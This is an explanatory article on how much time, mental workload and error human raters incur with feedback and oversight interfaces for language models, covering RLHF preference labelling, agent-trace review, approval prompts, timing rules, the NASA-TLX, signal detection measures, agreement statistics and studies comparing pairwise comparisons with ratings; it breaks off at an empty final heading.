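# The human effort cost of feedback and oversight interfaces, and how to measure it

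## What do feedback and oversight interfaces ask people to do?

Companies that build large language models rely on people to judge what the models produce. Some of these judgments are used in training. For example, a person picks the better of two answers to a question, and later models learn from the choice. Other judgments are used to check a system already in use. For example, a person reviews the work of an AI agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and decides whether to accept it. A rater is a person who judges AI outputs for either purpose. A feedback interface is the screen, the question and the permitted answers through which the rater gives a judgment.

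How much time and mental effort a judgment takes, and how likely it is to be wrong, depend on the interface as well as the task and the rater. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because researchers have done little to study how small changes in an interface affect its users.

### From a click to a trained model

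People can often tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. Developers collect judgments from raters and use them to train a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This last stage needs far more scores than people could supply, so the reward model provides them instead.

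*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the steps a rater follows to compare two answers. The rater first writes a prompt. Suppose it is "My train leaves at 14:10 and takes 2 hours 55 minutes. Can I make a 17:15 meeting ten minutes' walk from the station?" Two variants of the model each write an answer. Answer A gives the arrival time as 17:05 and warns that the walk leaves no margin. Answer B is friendlier, but gives the arrival time as 16:55 and promises ten minutes to spare. The rater has to choose one and label it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. In this example, the rater would work out the arrival time, choose A and label it "better".

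The training data now hold the prompt, A as the chosen answer, B as the rejected one, and the strength label. Whatever else went through the rater's head is gone. The reward model is a copy of the chat model with its final layer changed, so that it outputs a single number where it used to predict the next word. It scores the prompt with A, then the prompt with B. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts the two scores into a probability:

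P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r(A)−r(B))))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score means little by itself. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.8 for A gives 0.69, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

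Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If r(A) is 1.2, r(B) is 0.4 and the rater chose A, that probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Training adjusts the reward model's weights slightly to lower the loss, which widens the gap between r(A) and r(B). If the rater had clicked B by mistake, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores harder, in the wrong direction. How much such mistakes matter depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern.

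Touvron and colleagues also use the strength label. Before computing the loss, they subtract a margin from the score difference, which is larger for clear preferences than for close calls. With an illustrative margin of 1, the loss in the example rises from 0.37 to 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that did not use preference strength in this way. Raters chose a point on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to A or B for training, so any thought raters gave to the finer distinction was not passed on to the reward model.

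Meta used the finished reward models in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chat model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the chat model trains on the best. In proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reward model scores the chat model's answers during training, and the chat model shifts towards answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. No rater looks at these answers during training. If raters tended to reward a warm tone and didn't check the arithmetic, the chat model will get warmer, but its arithmetic may not improve. *Lecture 8*, from the lecture series published alongside Lambert's book, says more generally that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, the annotator's psychology, and the effects of the annotation interface into one number.

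Some methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but a person still has to choose between them.

### The main types of interface

The train question can be used in many interfaces besides Meta's. The table shows what the person using each one has to do. In the last two rows, the user has given the question to an agent that can look up timetables and buy tickets.

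| Interface | The person reads | The person decides | The person enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The prompt and answer B | How good B is on its own | A score from 1 to 5, or a thumb up or down |
| Comparison | The prompt, A and B | Which is better, and perhaps by how much | One point on a scale from A to B |
| Ranking | The prompt, A, B and two more answers | The order of all four | An ordered list |
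| Error marking | The prompt and B, phrase by phrase | Which words are at fault, in what way and how badly | A highlight on "16:55", marked "calculation, major" |
| Critique | The prompt and B | What is wrong or right with B, and why | "The train arrives at 17:05, so there is no time to spare" |
| Rating with AI assistance | The prompt, B and an AI's comments on B | Whether the comments are right, and then how good B is | A score |
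| Review of an agent trace | The agent's answer and the record of its steps | Whether the steps support the answer | Accept or reject, sometimes with the faulty step |
| Approval prompt | "Buy one ticket for the 14:10, £64?" | Whether to let this action happen | Allow or deny |

A rater who scores a single answer has no other answer to compare it with. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this puts a heavy burden on the rater to stay consistent, since the same answer should get the same score in the morning and in the afternoon. A comparison gives the rater a second answer to judge against, but the rater can choose between them without finding out whether either is correct. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown.

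The permitted answers also differ, even among interfaces that look alike. Meta's raters could not declare a tie, so those who saw no difference had to pick a side, though they could use the weakest label to indicate that they were unsure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and chose from five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add notes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts interfaces by the number of possible answers: binary, discrete (as with a rating scale or a ranking) or effectively infinite, as when a person writes freely.

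A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise comparisons, and the rater reads the prompt only once. But the rater has to keep all four answers in mind.

Error marking records where a response goes wrong, which a comparison leaves out. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example that combines three interfaces on one screen. Annotators read a query, a source document and two long responses. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list of 20 attributes for liking and 19 for disliking, and they could add free text. Then they chose between the two responses and briefly explained the choice.

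A critique states the reasons for a judgment in words. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues instead uses "critique" for any explicit verdict on a single piece of behavior, often just "good" or "bad", which counts as a rating in the table.

AI assistance changes what the rater judges. If the comments on answer B include the train's arrival time, 17:05, the rater only has to check one sum. If the comments describe B's arithmetic as correct, a rater who trusts them will give B a high score, while a rater who doesn't must do the sum anyway, so reading the extra paragraph only added work.

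Reviewing an agent's work involves much more reading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) use the word "trace" for the information that a system outputs about an agent's progress, and say it should let users find errors accurately and without needless effort. Traces vary in content. For software agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists tool calls with their arguments, the results, and running commentary in ordinary language. The baseline screen in *HANSEL* (2026), a study of web agents, showed the final response, links to the pages visited and a step-by-step list of actions. In the train example, the final answer would not show that the agent had read the Sunday column, so a reviewer might have to open the timetable page to find out.

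An approval prompt is the shortest item in the table to read, but it can be the hardest to answer well. It arrives before the action, often while the person is doing something else, and the screen may not show the fact they need to decide, such as whether the ticket is for the right day. A wrong approval also has a more direct effect than a wrong comparison, because it lets the purchase go through, whereas the comparison is one label among thousands.

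### Time, workload and error

The cost of a judgment has three parts. Time is how long the person actively works on the item. Workload is the task's mental demand, which researchers gauge with questionnaires or with performance on a second task. Error is the share of judgments that differ from a reference label, the answer researchers treat as correct. In oversight, error includes the dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through. Metz and colleagues use nearly the same division, grouping time and cognitive effort under "ease" and listing accuracy, consistency and mislabeling under a separate quality, "precision".

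Time is the easiest measure to log, but it isn't enough on its own, and neither is accuracy or a workload questionnaire. Suppose three people answer the train question. The first likes B's tone, clicks it within ten seconds without strain, and is wrong. The second works out the arrival time in their head while keeping track of both answers, and is right almost as quickly, but could not do this all afternoon. The third checks a journey planner in a second window, takes a full minute with little mental effort, and is also right. Judged on time alone, the first rater would come out ahead. Accuracy alone would not separate the second from the third, and a workload questionnaire would give the first and third similarly low scores.

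Metz and colleagues say that response time typically rises with cognitive load and can serve as a proxy for it. That seems fair within one interface and one kind of task. It is much less safe for comparing interfaces, since a new display may speed people up by making the answer easier to see or by making it easier to skip the reading.

The parts also affect one another over a working day. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that fatigue can lower the quality of later labels, and that a screen that tires people may therefore require more labels in total.

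These demands matter more because rater hours are limited. Lambert describes a smaller data contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Reading alone takes up much of such a budget. Meta's Llama 2 dataset held about 1.4 million comparisons, with answers averaging 234 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 175 words. At 250 words a minute, reading each pair of answers once would take roughly 33,000 hours, not counting the time spent choosing between them.

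When rater hours are fixed, the choice of interface affects both how many judgments are collected and how good they are. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 rater hours, an interface that needs two minutes per comparison yields 30,000 labels. If a fifth are wrong, 24,000 are right and 6,000 wrong. An interface that needs three minutes but halves the error rate yields 18,000 right and 2,000 wrong. It isn't obvious which set would train the better reward model. If the slower interface also collects error marks, a count of labels leaves out some of the feedback raters gave.

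### Raters who never get tired

Much of the research on reward learning uses simulated raters instead of people. In a task with a known score, such as a video game, a program marks whichever behavior scored higher as preferred. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that many studies test new algorithms this way, and suggest that the difficulty of building an interface and handling delayed, unreliable answers may be the reason. Simulated raters are cheap, and they let researchers compare methods under identical conditions. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe synthetic feedback as "always reliable, consistent and fast". Simulated raters do not get tired or distracted, and they do not need time to read. Researchers can add random mistakes to the feedback, but that does not tell them how long a person would have needed.

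Such experiments usually compare methods by the number of labels needed to reach a given performance. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues call this unfair, because some methods make each label harder for a person to give. In active learning, for example, an algorithm picks the questions, and one common rule selects the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these pairs have nearly equal scores. They are also the hardest for a human to tell apart, but a simulated rater answers them as fast as any others.

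Language models can also stand in for human judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to choose pairs for preference data, used a large model to score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the higher average became the preferred one. Its stated aim was to run controlled comparisons on a large scale at lower annotation cost, not to fully replace human judgment. Unlike a program that reads off a known score, a model judge makes mistakes, but they may not be the mistakes a tired person makes. Its running time also doesn't show how long a person would spend on the same pair.

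## How are time, workload and error measured?

### Time

Wall-clock time is the time between an item loading and the rater submitting an answer, both of which an interface can log. It includes reading and thinking, but also interruptions such as phone calls and lunch. Active time estimates the part spent working on the item. Researchers calculate it by removing idle periods, and their method for doing so can change the result considerably.

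Suppose a rater judges ten pairs of answers, with wall-clock times of 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75, 160 and 900 seconds. During the 900-second item, the rater left for 840 seconds to make coffee. During the 160-second item, the rater sat still for 100 seconds, trying to decide. The true working time is 660 seconds, or 66 seconds per comparison.

| Rule applied to the same log | Seconds per comparison |
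|---|---|
| Mean wall-clock time | 150 |
| Median wall-clock time | 57.5 |
| Mean after removing pauses over five minutes | 66 |
| Mean after removing pauses over 30 seconds | 56 |
| Mean after dropping items more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median | 55 |

The interquartile range is the span of the middle half of the times, here 25 seconds. Three of the rules give almost the same figure, but all three figures are too low because they leave out the time the rater spent thinking about the hardest pair.

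The cut-off for idle time varies widely between published studies. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed professional annotators from the start of a comparison to the last click on a rating, and removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds. The mean time was 56 or 57 seconds, depending on the dataset, and the median was 47 or 48. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses edit logs to estimate how long people took to do office tasks. It ends a work session only after a gap of more than an hour, so a 50-minute lunch would count as work. That may be defensible when people read web pages between edits, but it means the two studies' times can't be compared. *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020), a study of students' online homework, handles this problem sensibly by graphing the estimated working time under a range of cut-offs.

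A short cut-off for idle time, such as 30 seconds, could delete the most effortful part of the job, because a rater who has stopped moving the mouse may be reading closely. *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research* (2026) similarly reports that researchers often take a translator's long pauses between keystrokes as signs of difficulty.

Trimming removes whole items instead of pauses. CH-Wang and colleagues used the 1.5-interquartile-range rule from the table to reduce the influence of breaks. Psychologists have argued about such rules for years because reaction times pose the same problem. *Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers* concludes that valid and invalid times overlap, so any cut-off will reject some good data, keep some bad data, or both. For one typical distribution, the common cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations above the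 mean would discard about 3% of responses. *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods* reports no consensus on whether outliers or their removal do more harm. When two interfaces are compared and one produces more items that really do take long, a shared cut-off will remove more of that interface's items and make it look faster.

Whether to report the mean or the median depends on why some items take so long. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020), crowd workers labeling sentence pairs took a mean of 18.7 seconds per item on one dataset and a median of 12.7. The researchers trusted the median because breaks had inflated the mean. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marking faults in AI-generated robot videos took a median of 5 minutes per clip and a mean of 8. The mean was higher because long clips take longer to check. Two passes over 914 clips at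 8 minutes each come to 244 hours, almost exactly the 245 logged, while an estimate from the median would be 152 hours.

A median time can differ depending on whether it is calculated across all items or for each rater first. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compares an older method of marking translation errors, MQM, in which raters classify each error and give its severity, with a simpler one in which they give only the severity. Across all paragraphs pooled together, the median time was 38 seconds with MQM and 29 with the simpler method, a reduction of 23%. When each rater's median was taken first and then averaged, the times were 49 and 34 seconds, which the paper gives as a 32% reduction and cites in its conclusion. Different people used the two methods, and raters' speeds can vary a lot. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared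 the same 60 pairs of short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Because raters can differ this much, a fair test of two interfaces has each rater use both.

The measured saving also depends on the unit. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters started from error marks that an AI had already filled in. Time per segment of text fell only from 58 seconds to 52, while time per error mark fell from 71 to 31, mostly because there were three times as many marks. Yamaguchi (2026), in *voxmap-studio*, logged active time and the number of edits for labeling who speaks when in a recording. Starting from an automatic draft with doubtful segments highlighted cut the edits from 761 to 278, but the time per minute of audio only from 115 seconds to 101. This was one annotator working on three files per condition, so the sizes of these reductions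 mean little.

Per-item timers miss some of the work. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an added step that draws out annotators' relevant life experience. Time per item stayed flat or fell slightly, but the median session grew from 43.8 to 51.4 minutes, and time spent on things other than annotation grew from 7.9 to 18.6 minutes. Timers built into different tools may also start and stop at different points, so Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, timed their raters externally when they compared two translation-rating platforms.

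Workers on crowdsourcing platforms often accept several tasks at once and finish them one by one, so the time from acceptance to submission includes waiting. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) reports median hourly pay under three ways of measuring time. The median across tasks was $2.54 when each task was timed from acceptance to submission. When overlapping tasks were merged into blocks of work, the median across blocks was $3.18, and it fell to $1.77 when gaps of up to a minute between tasks were also counted. Part of the difference comes from changing the unit from a task to a block. Across workers, the three medians were closer, at $1.77, $2.11 and $1.99.

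Quotas can also distort time logs in commercial annotation. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of annotation centers, describes supervisors who tracked hourly counts and let people go to lunch only after they reached 25 items an hour. Logs from such a center would measure the pace required of the raters rather than the time the judgments needed.

### Workload

Time and error counts don't measure how hard a rater had to strain, so researchers usually ask the rater. By far the most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s for work such as flying aircraft. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

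After a task, the person gives a rating from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure the person also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The weight of a scale is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The score is

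TLX = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆)/15

where r is a rating and w its weight. Suppose a rater has spent an hour comparing long answers and gives these responses:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

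The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. Most researchers now skip the weights and take a plain average, known as the raw TLX, which is 47.5 here. Much of the gap comes from physical demand, which hardly applies to reading at a desk but counts for a sixth of the plain average. Some papers, including the one by Kuo and colleagues, add up the six ratings, for a maximum of 600. A reader who sees "TLX = 48" therefore needs to know which version it is.

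*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) summarizes criticisms of the questionnaire. Moroney and colleagues objected that the weighting takes time. Other researchers found that weighted and raw scores often correlate so highly that the weights add nothing, and Hendy and colleagues suggested that a single overall rating would work as well. Kosch and colleagues argue that the questionnaire was not designed for computer interfaces and that a total score can hide which kind of demand produced it.

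In a review 20 years after the original, Hart treated the weights as optional. Across 29 studies, the raw, unweighted version had been more sensitive than the weighted one in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick." She also took the correlation between the scales as a sign that they measure aspects of one underlying thing.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo favor the weights more. They had people do a small chart-reading task, fill in one version of the questionnaire, and then use the questionnaire to rate the questionnaire itself. In the group that did the full procedure, the ratings averaged 51.81 without weights and 65.29 with them. The full version took a median of 156 seconds against 81, and median frustration with it was 70 against 40. Only 20 people finished the study, seven of them in the full-procedure group, so the exact numbers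 deserve little trust. It is still clear from the arithmetic that the weights can change a score by more than ten points. It is harder to say whether the weighted score is more accurate, because there is no independent measure of felt workload to check it against.

For a rater who judges hundreds of items, even 81 seconds is too long to spend after each one. A shorter option is the scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992 for research on learning. Raters report how much mental effort they invested by choosing one of nine answers, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". This takes seconds, so they can do it after every item, and researchers can see effort rise or fall over a session. But a single rating can't show whether the effort came from a hard question or a badly laid out page. Like the NASA-TLX, the scale also depends on people's ability to notice and report their own effort, and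 on each person using it fairly consistently across conditions.

The second-task method avoids self-report. While judging answers, the rater also presses a key whenever a tone sounds. The more attention the judging takes, the slower the reaction. If a rater reacts in 350 milliseconds with no other task, in 500 while using one interface and in 650 while using another, the second interface is probably more demanding. The main weakness, as Kuo and colleagues point out, is that the extra task can itself increase the load of the first one. Raters may also favor one task over the other, for instance by ignoring the answers to catch the tones, so researchers need to check the quality of the judgments as well. The method and a questionnaire can also give different results for the same task, as they did in a study of comparisons and ratings.

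Researchers have recently tried to predict workload without asking users. Kuo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, play a human user and fill in the NASA-TLX, then compared its scores with those of 162 people, 54 on each of three tasks (drafting an email, shopping on a website, and solving a mystery with a chatbot). Each person did a baseline version, a version with a harder task, and a version with a worse presentation. The model did best when it carried out the task in the role of a person. Its average scores then correlated with the human ones at up to 0.834. Part of that correlation may be easy to achieve, because it is calculated across all six scales and it is easy to guess that writing to a chatbot involves little physical demand.

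The simulation did worse at showing whether a bad design or a harder task adds more to the score, which is what an interface designer would want to know. On the badly designed shopping page, item names appeared only when the user hovered over a picture, and sizes were given as numbers that users had to look up in a separate guide. People's total score rose by 79 points over the baseline on this page, and by 37 when the task was harder. The simulated user's score rose by 32 on the badly designed page and by 66 on the harder task. The order was also reversed in the email task, though the human difference there was small, and the reversal persisted when the researchers tried Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5. In its comments on the shopping page, the model didn't mention the hidden item names. So a simulated user may be good enough for detecting that a change has made things worse, but not yet for choosing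 between two designs.

### Error

Rater accuracy, the share of judgments that match the reference label, can be nearly useless when flaws are rare. If five of 100 pieces of work are flawed, a reviewer who approves all 100 is 95% accurate but misses every flawed one.

Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy mixes together: how well a person can tell flawed items from sound ones, and how ready they are to raise an objection. It needs two rates. The hit rate, or catch rate, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer also rejects. The measure of discrimination is

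d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects flawed and sound items equally often.

| Reviewer | Flaws caught, of 5 | Sound items rejected, of 95 | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | undefined |
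| Objects sparingly | 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.1 |
| Objects readily | 4 | 10 | 89% | 2.1 |

A reviewer who objects readily can have the lowest accuracy in a group but the same d′ as a reviewer who objects sparingly. d′ measures how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed work from sound work, separately from how much evidence of a flaw they need before rejecting something. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a false alarm. Reviewers' confidence ratings won't settle this, because people can be confident in an approval and still have missed the error.

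d′ also misleads when there are few flawed items. Had the reviewer who objects readily caught three flaws instead of four, d′ would have dropped from 2.1 to 1.5. The reviewer who approves everything is a stranger case. z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers commonly add half an item to each count and one to each total before calculating. Here that gives a d′ of about 1.2, a respectable score for somebody who may not have read anything. With five flaws, the raw counts are more informative than any formula.

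Researchers plant errors to get enough flawed items with known answers. *Error Span Annotation* replaced part of a translation with random words and compared a simpler rating method with MQM. Which method detected more of the damage depended on how detection was measured. Raters using the simpler method marked 56% of the planted errors, against 76% for those using MQM. But they also gave each translation an overall score, and they scored the damaged text lower than the original in 86% of cases, against 78% for MQM. Yamaguchi's tool inserts fake speech segments into silent stretches of audio and records whether the annotator deletes them, accepts them after listening, or never touches them, which separates wrong judgments from missing ones. Both kinds of planted error are crude, though, so a rater who spots them could still miss a subtler one, such as an arrival time that is wrong by ten minutes.

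For many judgments there is no reference label, and researchers report agreement between raters instead. Two people who both approve 95% of items at random will agree about 90% of the time, so the raw percentage needs a correction for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled randomly among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means raters disagree more than expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. On an ordered scale, it can treat 1 versus 5 as a bigger disagreement than 4 versus 5.

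The correction can itself produce odd results. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 items and agreed on 99.5% of them, but their chance-corrected agreement (by Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two raters) was 0. They had accepted nearly everything and differed on one item. If those 400 answers were shuffled into random pairs, one pair in 200 would still disagree, so alpha is 0 as well. With only one rejection, the data can't show whether the annotators would agree on what to reject, so the zero doesn't mean they were careless.

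High agreement doesn't make the raters right, either. Suppose all the raters prefer answer B to the train question because of its friendly tone, and none of them adds up the times. On other questions, they all favor whichever answer sounds more formal. Alpha could be 1 even though every judgment of the train question is wrong. Raters who share a habit, a misleading instruction or a faulty AI hint will make the same mistakes, and measuring agreement can't reveal those mistakes.

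Low agreement is just as ambiguous. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three annotators re-judged 500 pairs of AI-generated music clips, and their choices matched the original labels about 75% of the time. If both options were equally common, that is a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.5. But musical taste varies, so a rater who disagrees with a quarter of the labels may not have made any mistakes. Raters also differ in how they use the answer options. In the study by He and colleagues, some chose "neutral" much more often than others, and the habit carried over from judging helpfulness to judging harmlessness. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference among professional translators, who could disagree about whether the same error was minor or major.

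Riley and colleagues suggest measuring stability instead, meaning how often a repeat of the whole study would put the systems in the same order. Agreement on single items can be a poor guide to stability. Their English–Chinese raters agreed less than their English–German raters about how to rank translations of a single document (a rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40), but more about the ranking over all shared documents (0.85 against 0.69). Stability is a good test for anyone choosing between systems, but it doesn't reveal errors that recur in every repeat.

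Researchers need evidence to decide whether disagreement between raters reflects taste or noise. The story-comparison study had one rater who worked far faster than the other six. One version of the paper calls this rater's judgments a "valid, stable contribution" to the range of human preference, while another acknowledges that its checks don't rule out noise as a cause of the group's low agreement. Giving raters the same items again is a better test, since a person with a settled taste should choose the same way twice. *Error Span Annotation* reports such a test after two months. With the simpler method, raters' new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.40, while the scores of two separate groups correlated at 0.48. If stable personal standards had caused most of the disagreement, raters' new scores should have correlated more strongly with their own earlier scores than with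 other people's.

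## Are comparisons easier than ratings?

Developers often choose comparisons over ratings because they expect comparing to be easier for raters and more reliable. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) gives the usual reason, that scoring requires a consistent standard. This argument is old and fairly good, but the evidence is more mixed, partly because studies often count a comparison as one judgment even though the rater has to read two answers.

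### Thurstone's argument

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who judge the same pair of things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression an item makes on a person fluctuates around a typical value. His law connects the distance between two items' typical values with how often people prefer one to the other:

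S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions. x₁₂ is z(p), where p is the share of judgments that favor item 1 and z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single judgment.

The case for comparing depends on r, the correlation between a judge's impressions of the two items. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both of two handwriting samples. This makes r positive, and much of the mood's effect cancels out when the judge compares the samples. Suppose answer A is typically one point better than answer B, and the impression of each varies with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will prefer A 84% of the time if r is 0.5, but only 76% of the time if r is 0. Errors don't cancel in this way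 when a rater scores A on Monday and B on Friday, or when a developer compares one rater's 6 with another rater's 5.

Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample can make its neighbor look worse than it would alone, which makes r negative. He thought this contrast was slight for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings, so he set r to zero for those. But if r is zero, there is no shared mood to cancel, and comparing loses its main advantage. So the argument gives a reason to expect comparisons to be more reliable when raters' standards drift or differ, but it doesn't show how much more reliable.

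### Time per task and time per judgment

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the claim on seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each. About half the workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The rest saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number. To make the two groups' answers comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into choices by comparing the answers each worker gave to consecutive questions.

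In all seven tasks, workers who compared items made fewer errors and finished sooner than workers who rated them. But the published times are for the whole task, and workers who compared gave half as many answers, since ten photographs make only five pairs. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reuses the data from six of the tasks, are consistent with this reading. Comparing has a less clear advantage in median time per answer.

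| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Estimating ages | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
| Rating the relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 11 | 9 |
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |

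The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. One comparison was much quicker than one score only where the score required counting or estimating a large number. Rating taglines is probably the closest of these tasks to judging a chatbot's answers. Comparing two taglines took about one and a half times as long as scoring one, with almost the same level of disagreement. To find the better of two taglines, comparing them therefore took about a quarter less time than scoring both.

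The misspelling task suggests that some of the time saved by comparisons comes from less careful work. Workers who compared paragraphs got through eight in 144 seconds, while those who counted mistakes took 525. But the workers who compared were wrong 40% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time. They had probably skimmed, since people can answer "Which has more mistakes?" without counting. Asking for a number at least encourages them to count.

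Shah and colleagues argue that comparisons and ratings give different results because people don't compare two items by scoring both in their heads. If they did, a direct comparison could not be more accurate than a pair of scores, but it often was.

### Four formats and their workload

Error rates and times don't measure how hard the work feels. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured this directly for four ways of teaching an AI system. They recruited 150 people online and kept the 144 who completed the study properly. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and half on captioning photographs. Everyone used all four teaching methods, in an order that varied between participants.

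| Format | Lunar-lander task | Captioning task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Thumb up or down | Judge one video of a landing | Judge one caption |
| Comparison | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Marking the best part | Select the best stretch of a video | Select the parts of the photograph that best support the caption |

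The researchers timed each answer and asked how confident the participant was in it. After each format, participants rated their mental effort on Paas's nine-point scale and answered questions about frustration and ease of use. They also had a second task, pressing a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink.

Marking the best part did worst on nearly every measure. It took the longest in both tasks, and participants rated it the most effortful, the most frustrating and the hardest to use.

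The results for comparison are less uniform. In the lunar-lander task, comparing took significantly longer than giving a thumb up or down, and participants rated it as harder and were less confident in their answers. Much of the extra time may be viewing time, since a comparison meant watching two videos instead of one. In the captioning task, where the second option added a single word, the two formats didn't differ significantly in time or self-rated effort, but participants were still more confident in their thumb ratings. When participants ranked the formats at the end, the captioning group placed thumbs above comparison, but the lunar-lander group placed comparison above thumbs, so people don't necessarily prefer the quickest format.

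Workload results differed in the second task, captioning. Participants reacted to the pink circle fastest while marking the best part of the photograph, the format they had rated as hardest. By reaction time alone, marking would be the least demanding of the four formats. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on each of these items and so had more chances to respond to the circle. It's also possible that selecting squares on a still photograph is tedious but leaves attention free. Either way, researchers using only one of the two measures would have confidently concluded that marking was either the easiest or the hardest format, depending on the measure.

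The researchers deliberately chose the easiest version of each format, used one-word captions, and asked each participant only five questions per format. They did not score the accuracy of the answers. The study can't show how much effort it takes to compare two long chatbot answers, where a person has to remember the first while reading the second. It does show that comparing doesn't always take the least effort, even when there is almost nothing to read.

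### Agreement among professional raters

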